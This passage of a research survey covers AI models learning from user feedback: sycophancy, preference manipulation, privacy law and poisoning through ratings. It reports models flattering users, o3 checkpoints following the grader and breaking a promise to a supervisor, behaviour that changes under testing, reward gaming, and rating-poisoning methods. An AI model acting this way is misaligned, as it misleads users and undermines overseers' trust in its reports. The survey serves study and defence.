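Measuring sycophancy is difficult because agreeing with a user is often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as sycophantic only when the model endorses something it should have corrected or qualified. An automatic grader judges both the user's claim and the response. It matched the majority label from three human labellers on 92% of 299 examples.

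They used this grader to check whether people prefer flattery. The table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable response, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid crowdworkers | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors comparing chatbots | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

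Overall, people only weakly prefer agreement, and much of that preference is for agreement with claims that deserve it. This is evidence against the idea that human feedback always teaches models to flatter. But visitors to Chatbot Arena, who most closely resemble ordinary users, strongly favoured agreement when someone was wrong about a moral or personal matter. The datasets also differ in their questions and responses, so differences between the people choosing may not fully explain the contrast.

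People may also value flattery because of how it makes them feel about themselves. The Korean article *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) summarises experiments that Cheng, Jurafsky and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026. Across 11 models, AI endorsed what users had done 49 percentage points more often than people, who did so 39% of the time. In experiments with 2,405 participants, one conversation with a flattering AI made people more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise or reconcile. They also trusted that AI more and were keener to use it again. A reward for satisfaction or return visits would therefore have favoured the flattering AI, even though it made people less willing to repair their relationships.

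### Does remembering the user make it worse?

Personalization seems to increase sycophancy in many models, but not all. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 people use a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. They then gave five models either a participant's conversations or a memory profile based on those conversations, and asked for advice on personal disputes.

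Memory profiles raised the rate of overly agreeable answers by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout gave more of these answers when given the full conversations, but not when given the profiles. GPT-5.1, the newest of the five models, showed no significant change with either profiles or conversations, so the effect is not inevitable.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models in October 2026, using invented users. Placing a matching profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Conversations with a different invented user also raised it, while long, impersonal analytical texts lowered it slightly. The models were therefore responding partly to the presence of personal material, regardless of whom it described.

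The way software stores memories also affects sycophancy. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared three memory systems with models that reread the old conversations. The memory systems produced more sycophancy, and much of the increase came from the step that extracts memories. Including the assistant's own turns or summarising the history reduced sycophancy. This may be because a list of what the user said keeps the user's mistaken opinions but leaves out the assistant's corrections. If so, the editable profiles that suit the human half of bidirectional alignment should also record where the assistant disagreed.

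### Which version of the person should judge?

Up to this point, the user's interests have stayed the same while their approval misrepresented them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study what happens when the interests themselves can change. Their model resembles an assistance game, except that θ, which stands for everything that affects how the person judges events, can change at every step. The assistant's action a influences both the next state s and the next θ:

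P(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

The same events can now have several total values, depending on whose judgement counts:

- Initial preferences: Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ; θ₀)
- Current preferences: Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ; θₜ)
- Final preferences: Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ; θ_final)

In their example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and rates seeing one at −100. Seeing one makes him a believer, and he then rates each further one at +100. Suppose showing him nothing is worth 0 and the system makes three choices.

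| Whose judgement counts | Conspiracy theories all three times | Nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at the start | −300 | 0 |
| Bob at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | 0 |
| Bob at the end | +300 | 0 |

Only the initial Bob objects to the conversion. Training methods favor the preferences people have at some times over those they have at others, usually without anyone having chosen this. Recommender systems that count clicks over time come closest to using current preferences. Standard RLHF, in which people judge responses after reading them, comes closer to using final preferences, so a response can earn as much reward by persuading the judge as by giving them what they already wanted.

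The numbers in Bob's example could also describe a developer who hates writing tests, has an assistant that insists on them, and comes to value them after the first round. The initial Bob may seem obviously right, but in the developer's case the final judgement seems wiser. Because the mathematics is identical in both cases, it can't be used to determine which change was legitimate. Carroll and colleagues make this point in general terms, and it is a serious difficulty for any method meant to follow preferences as they change. SDPO reversed what it had learned after a simulated user's tastes switched, and the reason for the switch didn't matter. With real users it does, because the assistant may have caused the change.

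Always using initial preferences is not safe either. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him believing them, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. Acting on initial preferences can also make someone miserable. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that always acted on his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

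### What no definition manages

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. One uses the preferences the person would have developed without the AI. Another permits only actions that leave that development unchanged. A third optimizes only one step ahead, and a fourth uses preferences that somebody has declared correct.

No single planning horizon rules out both slow persuasion and clickbait. Converting Bob yields a gain under current preferences only from the third step, so a system that planned two steps ahead would gain nothing by it. But a short horizon encourages clickbait, which yields an immediate gain and does its harm later, when users lose trust in the recommendations. A longer horizon discourages clickbait but makes slow persuasion more rewarding.

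The most cautious objective accepts a policy only if every version of the person would rate it at least as highly as no AI action. This protects Bob, but it also blocks the assistant that teaches the developer to value tests, because the developer's initial self objects. In many of the examples, doing nothing is the only policy this objective accepts.

Every objective Carroll and colleagues examined either permits influence that seems wrong or can be so restrictive that the system is useless. Their analysis already assumes that the system knows all of a person's possible preferences and how they change, so measuring preferences better would not solve the problem. This doesn't mean that every assistant must manipulate people. Teachers and friends change what others want without a general theory of when this is acceptable, and Carroll and colleagues think AI systems may also be able to reach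 acceptable compromises. Somebody has to choose the compromise for each use, though, and users should be able to find out what was chosen.

### Models that follow the grader

A model trained on feedback may learn what users want, or it may learn to work out what earns a high score. Its behaviour looks the same either way as long as what users want also earns a high score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) presents a way to distinguish the two, using models from OpenAI.

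Researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, an automatic grader rewards one style of Python code and users prefer another; in the other copy's documents, the styles are swapped. If both copies write in the style the grader supposedly rewards, they are following the grader rather than the users. The documents need to describe both preferences because a model that learned only about the grader might infer that users wanted the same style.

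The method mostly gave the right answer on models that had learned to please a known party, though it struggled with the one trained to please users. Højmark and colleagues then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader more often when its preferences conflicted with those of users or of OpenAI's leadership. This trend was clear on some tests and weak or uncertain on others. Behaviour changed comparatively little during the run when users' preferences conflicted with leadership's.

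In a test with more at stake than coding style, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but it could complete its task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version was the more honest of the two when honesty seemed to earn the reward, so an honesty test could have given a very misleading picture of it.

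This run used graded tasks rather than user feedback, and the models lacked the safety training of a released product, but the result is still relevant to systems that learn from use. Composer exploited particular gaps in its reward by making broken tool calls and asking needless questions. A model with a general habit of following the grader could look for such gaps in any new reward, including one based on user satisfaction. It might also behave well only when it expects to be checked.

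### Remedies and the evidence for them

When people approve work without checking it, the most natural remedy is to collect feedback later. A developer who approves code immediately may discover a bug a week later, and Cursor already measures whether edits stay in the codebase. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer time horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Later feedback should also help with flattery when its consequences become visible, such as when bad advice ends a friendship.

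However, delaying feedback can make matters worse when the system changes what people want. A month later, Bob will sincerely report that he is glad to have seen the conspiracy theories. The later he gives feedback, the more time the system has had to influence his preferences.

Combining several signals works better if they fail in different ways, as thumbs ratings, surviving edits and expert reviews do. But the GPT-4o update shows that adding a signal can also weaken the influence of the one that was preventing the problem. It therefore makes sense to keep some measures out of training, like the editing rate that revealed Composer's needless questions. Højmark and colleagues' results suggest that this has a limit too, since a model that can infer what a test measures may behave differently during it.

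Limits on influence are the only remedy here that directly targets changed preferences. The strictest limits forbid useful teaching, as the example of the developer and the tests shows. A milder version would allow changes that people say in advance they would welcome. The developer could ask to be nagged about tests, which would give the assistant permission to try to change that one preference. Carroll and colleagues' model has no explicit way to represent what people want their future preferences to be, and they suggest adding one.

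Some cases remain hard even with advance permission. In another of their examples, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If the assistant refuses, it overrides her present choice, but if it complies, her earlier instruction was pointless. It could remind her of the earlier instruction and then do as she says, but that means deciding how much authority to give her earlier self, which can't be settled for her by learning from feedback.

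There is little evidence from people for any of these approaches. Cursor's measure of surviving edits comes from real developers, but its published A/B test didn't look for manipulation. OpenAI tried its update on real users and then restored the old version for all of them, but its two posts give no results for weighting long-term satisfaction more heavily. Williams and colleagues tested safety data and filters with simulated users, and Lang and colleagues tested their correction with an artificial evaluator. Carroll and colleagues' limits on influence are mathematical proposals.

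In a useful trial, researchers would first record what participants want, including which habits they would like to change. They would then randomly assign each participant to an assistant trained on immediate approval or one trained on a mix of signals, including delayed ones. Months later, they would ask participants to judge the outcome, show them their original answers, and ask whether they endorse any change since then.

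## Privacy, unrepresentative users and poisoned feedback

Participants in a trial like that would agree to let researchers keep months of their conversations. Many people whose conversations train a commercial assistant never made that choice, because the company collects the data unless they object.

### What providers do with conversations

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined 28 policy documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies appeared to train on consumers' chats by default, although the Stanford team had to infer this for Amazon from a notice in its chatbot. Neither Amazon nor Meta specified how to opt out. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept chats indefinitely, and only Microsoft described removing details such as names and phone numbers from chats before training.

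Most of these documents dated from May 2025. Anthropic had until then trained only on the chats of users who opted in, but it switched to an opt-out system that year. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) also recorded the change. *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) reported that training on chats by default was still the norm among major chatbots in September 2026.

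The table combines the Stanford findings with OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025).

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on consumer chats | On by default | On while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | On unless the user declines |
| How long the company keeps chats | Indefinitely | 18 months by default, or up to 3 years after human review | 5 years |
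| Effect of opting out | New chats stay out of training | New chats stay out of training | New chats stay out, and storage falls to 30 days |
| Effect of rating an answer after opting out | The whole conversation may enter training | The last 24 hours of chats may enter training | The whole conversation may enter training |
| Business accounts | Off by default | Separate terms | Off by default |

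Rating an answer therefore partly overrides the opt-out. A developer who has turned training off and then clicks thumbs-down on one bad function may release everything in that conversation, including the code they pasted at the start. The same applies to Anthropic's business products, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*

User data can be exposed after it is collected, as an incident in September 2026 showed. OpenAI found 53 instances in which its AI agents had taken images users had uploaded to ChatGPT and posted them to image-hosting sites under unlisted links. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) reports that the images had passed through a filter meant to disconnect them from their owners, and that these users had "agreed" to training. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third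 party incidents*, says more precisely that the users had not opted out.

### What EU and US law require

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for using personal data. Google relies on "legitimate interests" for training on Gemini chats, and asks for consent only for certain features and for audio and live recordings. To rely on legitimate interests, a company must show that it has such an interest, that using the data is necessary for it, and that people's own interests and rights don't outweigh it. Ireland's Data Protection Commission describes this test in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026). The commission supervises many of the largest technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland.

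The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, accepted in a 2024 opinion that legitimate interests can justify AI training, but left the details open. In *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, Lölfing counted "case by case" 16 times in the opinion and "may" or "might" 161 times.

Several companies had planned to train models on private emails and messages that their AI agents could read. On 4 December, Ireland's Data Protection Commission said in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026) that the companies had dropped these plans and that such training breaches the GDPR. One reason is that the other people in a conversation probably don't know about the agent. The same concern applies to any method that, like LongNAP, learns from everything on a user's screen. The Commission also said that companies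 may not train on health data or other specially protected categories unless they fully comply with the GDPR.

The United States has no general federal privacy law. California's law, the broadest of the state laws, gives residents rights to see, correct and delete their data and to limit the use of sensitive information, but it doesn't ban companies from collecting personal data. The Federal Trade Commission has made three companies delete models built with personal data, though by 2025 it had not acted against a large chatbot developer over privacy.

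### Why deletion stops at the weights

A company can erase a user's stored conversation in seconds, but this doesn't undo the conversation's effect on a model already trained on it. Training on the conversation slightly changed a very large number of weights, and later training changed the same weights again, so no particular set of weights contains that user's contribution.

The exact remedy is to retrain the model without the person's data. In 2021, Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the computation this takes by splitting the data into parts and training a separate model on each, so that a deletion affects only one model. This is awkward for a chatbot, which is normally one large model. Other methods use less computation by adjusting the trained model to reduce the influence of the unwanted data, but it is hard to prove that no influence remains.

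Deletion is even harder when a model learns from live use. Suppose a developer asks Cursor to delete their data after it has released 100 more versions of its agent. Cursor could retrain on everyone else's records, but those records are reactions to suggestions that the developer's feedback helped shape. Nobody knows how people would have reacted to a model that had never learned from that developer.

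Providers don't promise to remove a user's data completely. If someone deletes a conversation with Claude, Anthropic leaves it out of future training. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* warns that deletion rights are limited and that acting on requests about training data is complex. A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* notes that a model trained on personal data cannot always count as anonymous, so EU data protection law may still apply to its weights. The lightweight personalization methods avoid much of this difficulty because a company can completely delete a written profile or a 324-byte record.

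### Learning from choices the company can't see

Another option is to limit in advance how much a model can learn about anyone. Differential privacy does this by requiring that, for every possible result of training,

P(result with a person's data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. One person's data can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely when ε is 1, but up to nearly 3,000 times as likely when ε is 8.

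The simplest method protects single choices. When ε is 1, the user's device reports the true choice 73% of the time and the opposite choice 27% of the time. If 80% of developers prefer explained code, the company sees 64%. It knows how often devices flip the answer, so it can recover the true figure as (0.64 − 0.27) / (0.73 − 0.27), or about 0.80. But it needs nearly seven times as many choices as it would without this protection to get the same precision, which would cancel much of the tenfold reduction from asking well-chosen questions. When ε is 3, it needs about a third more. This method hides only which answer the person picked, and the conversation itself usually reveals far more.

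To protect a person's whole contribution, the company adds noise during training:

1. It computes how each person's data would change the model.
2. It shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed limit.
3. It averages the changes and adds random noise scaled to the limit.
4. It updates the model and adds the step to a running total of ε.

Suppose each user's contribution is limited to 1 and the batch has 1,000 users. One person can move the average by at most 0.001, and noise of about that size hides their contribution. If every user's data pushes the model by 0.05 in the same direction, the signal is 50 times the noise. If only 2% of users push in that direction, the signal is 0.001, which is too small to distinguish from the noise. With 100,000 users, the noise can be a hundred times smaller and the minority's signal is clear, so protecting privacy interferes less with learning for companies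 that have many users.

Federated learning instead keeps the raw data on people's devices:

1. The company sends each device a small reward model.
2. The device trains it on its owner's choices.
3. The device sends back only the changes to the weights.
4. The company averages the changes from many devices and sends out the new version.

The model changes that devices send in federated learning can still reveal what a person chose, so engineers often add noise as well. Federated learning also does little for privacy when a chatbot runs in a data centre, because the company needs to receive the messages to answer them. It makes more sense for a model on the user's own device.

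Privacy methods differ in how much they reduce a model's quality. *PluralLLM* (Srewa et al., 2025) trained a small model to predict different groups' preferences and found that federated training scored about 4% higher than pooling the data, so keeping data apart needn't reduce quality. Adding noise during training reduces it more. *PROPS* (Teku et al., 2025) protected preference labels in several stages, using the model from one stage to help label data for the next. At the same level of privacy, its win rates were up to three times as high as those of standard noisy training, which suggests that the standard method loses a lot of quality. Google's VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model trained with differential privacy from the start, was about as useful on its release in 2025 as ordinary models from five years earlier. Its privacy guarantee applies to each passage of 1,024 tokens, so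 someone who contributed hundreds of passages has much weaker protection.

### Who gives feedback and who doesn't

Privacy settings also determine whose preferences the model learns. Business users are excluded by default, so a consumer assistant may learn how to write code mainly from hobbyists, students and freelancers. People who opt out are missing too, and they probably care more about privacy than average. Microsoft excludes signed-in users under 18, and Google trains on the chats of users aged 13 to 18 only if they opt in.

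Few of the remaining users give clear feedback, as the WildChat counts showed, and researchers then narrow the group further. Jin and colleagues, for example, excluded roughly half of WildChat by keeping only English conversations.

Even a moderate difference in how often people give ratings can reverse the result. Suppose 70% of developers prefer explained code and rate 1% of answers, while the other 30% prefer bare code and rate 5%. The smaller group then supplies 68% of the ratings. A shared reward model learns a reward gap of 0.76 in favour of bare code, and with β at 0.1 the best policy gives bare code more than 99.9% of the time. Pooling preferences would be a problem even if everyone rated answers at the same rate, but here it also favours the minority.

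If the company knows the two rates, it can count each rating from the quieter group five times. This restores the 70% share, but an estimate from 1,000 ratings is then only about as precise as one from 600 evenly weighted ratings. Weighting can't correct for people who never give feedback.

Paid annotators aren't representative either. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to train their instruction-following model. Of the 19 who answered a survey, about three-quarters were under 35 and none was 65 or over. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) compared models' answers to opinion polls with those of 60 groups of Americans. People aged 65 and over were among the groups whose views the models reflected worst. The annotators' ages may be one cause, but older people may also have written less of the text that models learn from.

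PRISM, the dataset Bose and colleagues used to test personal reward models, was an attempt to recruit more widely. Kirk and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries hold 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, often about values or controversial subjects, and linked each rating to a profile of the person who gave it. The ranking of the models changed with who was in the sample, so a company that chose a model using one country's ratings could choose the wrong one for another country. People in different groups also tended to raise different subjects. PRISM is still far from representative of the world's population, since the participants were online workers who conversed in English.

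Even if the people giving feedback are representative, they can't express values that neither response in a pair reflects. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the responses of 21 models. To build the Community Alignment dataset, the researchers therefore had a model write deliberately different responses, then collected almost 200,000 comparisons.

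### Shifting a model through ratings alone

Users may also give dishonest feedback. A user can't write directly into a model's training data, but can prompt the model until it produces a false answer and then rate that answer highly. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this is enough to change what the model later produces for everyone else.

They simulated one attacker among ordinary users. In the standard test, they trained a 7-billion-parameter open model on 2,000 examples, 200 of them from the attacker, using Kahneman-Tversky optimization, the method Williams and colleagues had used. The attacker tried to make the model treat an invented animal as real, repeat fake financial news, and write code that skips a security check.

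| Target | Two-option questions | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | 5% before, up to 65% after | No effect in the standard test |
| Fake financial news | 34% before, 81% after | No effect in the standard test |
| Insecure code | 53% after | 60% after |

The percentages show how often the model gave the attacker's answer. Random guessing would score 50% on the two-option questions, so the 53% for code is weak evidence by itself. On the open questions, which are closer to real use, the attack on code was much more successful than the other two. For the false claims, even 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000 produced the attacker's answer only 16% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to replace what it knows.

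The experiment's most worrying result is that the model still chose the fake news 73% of the time when 100 poisoned examples were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones. Ordinary ratings concern other subjects, so they don't counteract the false claim. If this holds at a larger scale, having millions of honest users gives little protection. But one in a hundred is still a large share for an attacker to supply, and the experiment didn't test one in a hundred thousand.

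The results also assume that the company trains on unfiltered ratings. Hillel and colleagues couldn't examine commercial safeguards. When they used DPO instead, the effect was 11% on two-option questions and 5% on open ones, much smaller than in the main results. But the model scored about the same on a general knowledge test before and after the attack, so ordinary release checks could easily miss the attack.

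### Defences, and whether live systems use them

A company can defend against this attack by limiting how many ratings it accepts from each account. With a limit of five, 200 poisoned ratings would take 40 accounts instead of one. The company can also ignore ratings on conversations in which the user steered the model towards a particular answer, or check highly rated claims against reliable sources. For code, it can use a scanner to look for known security flaws, though the scanner will miss new ones.

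Differential privacy also helps because it limits how much any one person, including an attacker, can change the model. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of picking up a false claim without the attacker's data. If ε is 1 for each person's whole contribution, one attacker can raise this chance to at most about 14%. The protection weakens quickly as more attackers work together. Three of them have a combined ε of 3, which raises the limit to 100%.

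Human review is probably the most reliable filter. Google's reviewers assess whether Gemini's responses were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones for training, so training need not rely on a user's rating alone. OpenAI also uses human reviewers, as Constantin (2026) describes in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*.

Public accounts of live learning contain little about protection against deliberate attacks. Cursor describes large batches and tests before each release, but not how it would detect a group of accounts that accept insecure code on purpose. Its reward for code that stays in place would be a weak obstacle, because an attacker could leave the code in a throwaway project. Companies have good reason to keep such defences secret, so they may have defences they haven't described, but outsiders can't judge how well the systems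 would resist an attack.

Training a separate model for each user limits the damage from false feedback, since a user who gives it mostly corrupts their own assistant. But separate models don't learn from other people, which was the main reason to train a shared model on feedback.

### Where the three goals conflict

A limit on ratings per person requires knowing which ratings came from the same person. Anthropic removes users' IDs from their chats before using them for training, and Google disconnects chats from accounts before outside reviewers see them. If nothing else links the records, 200 ratings from one attacker look like the views of 200 people. A company could apply the limit before it removes the IDs, or give each account a few anonymous tokens, each valid for one rating. Either method would stop a single attacker, but investigators who later found poisoned examples would have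 trouble tracing the rest of the attack.

Human review catches false feedback only because somebody reads the conversation. The more carefully a company checks, the more strangers see what users wrote.

Filters for unusual feedback can also remove legitimate feedback from small groups. Suppose 2% of developers use a screen reader, which reads text aloud, and consistently reject code with decorative comments. A filter that discards the 5% of accounts that disagree most with everyone else may be unable to distinguish these developers from a coordinated attack. Differential privacy can obscure their preferences too, without singling them out, as in the example with 1,000 users. In 2019, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that noisy training reduced accuracy most for groups that were already underrepresented.

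Giving small groups more weight would help correct this, but it requires knowing who belongs to them. Disability counts as health data under the GDPR, so the company would have to collect highly protected information to treat these developers fairly. Extra weight also helps attackers. If each rating from an underrepresented group counts five times, someone who pretends to belong to it needs only a fifth as many ratings to have the same effect.

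A recruited panel avoids some of these conflicts. Its members can consent, describe themselves and prove who they are, as PRISM's participants largely did, so the company can give minorities more weight without letting anonymous accounts claim it. Banerjee and colleagues estimated $1.30 per comparison, so 20,000 comparisons would cost about $26,000. Individual tastes could stay in profiles that users control and that never enter shared training. But a panel that judges sample answers is again a substitute for users. To learn how a developer's preferences change over months of real work, the company would have to pay panel members to use the assistant for their own projects and let the company keep the records.
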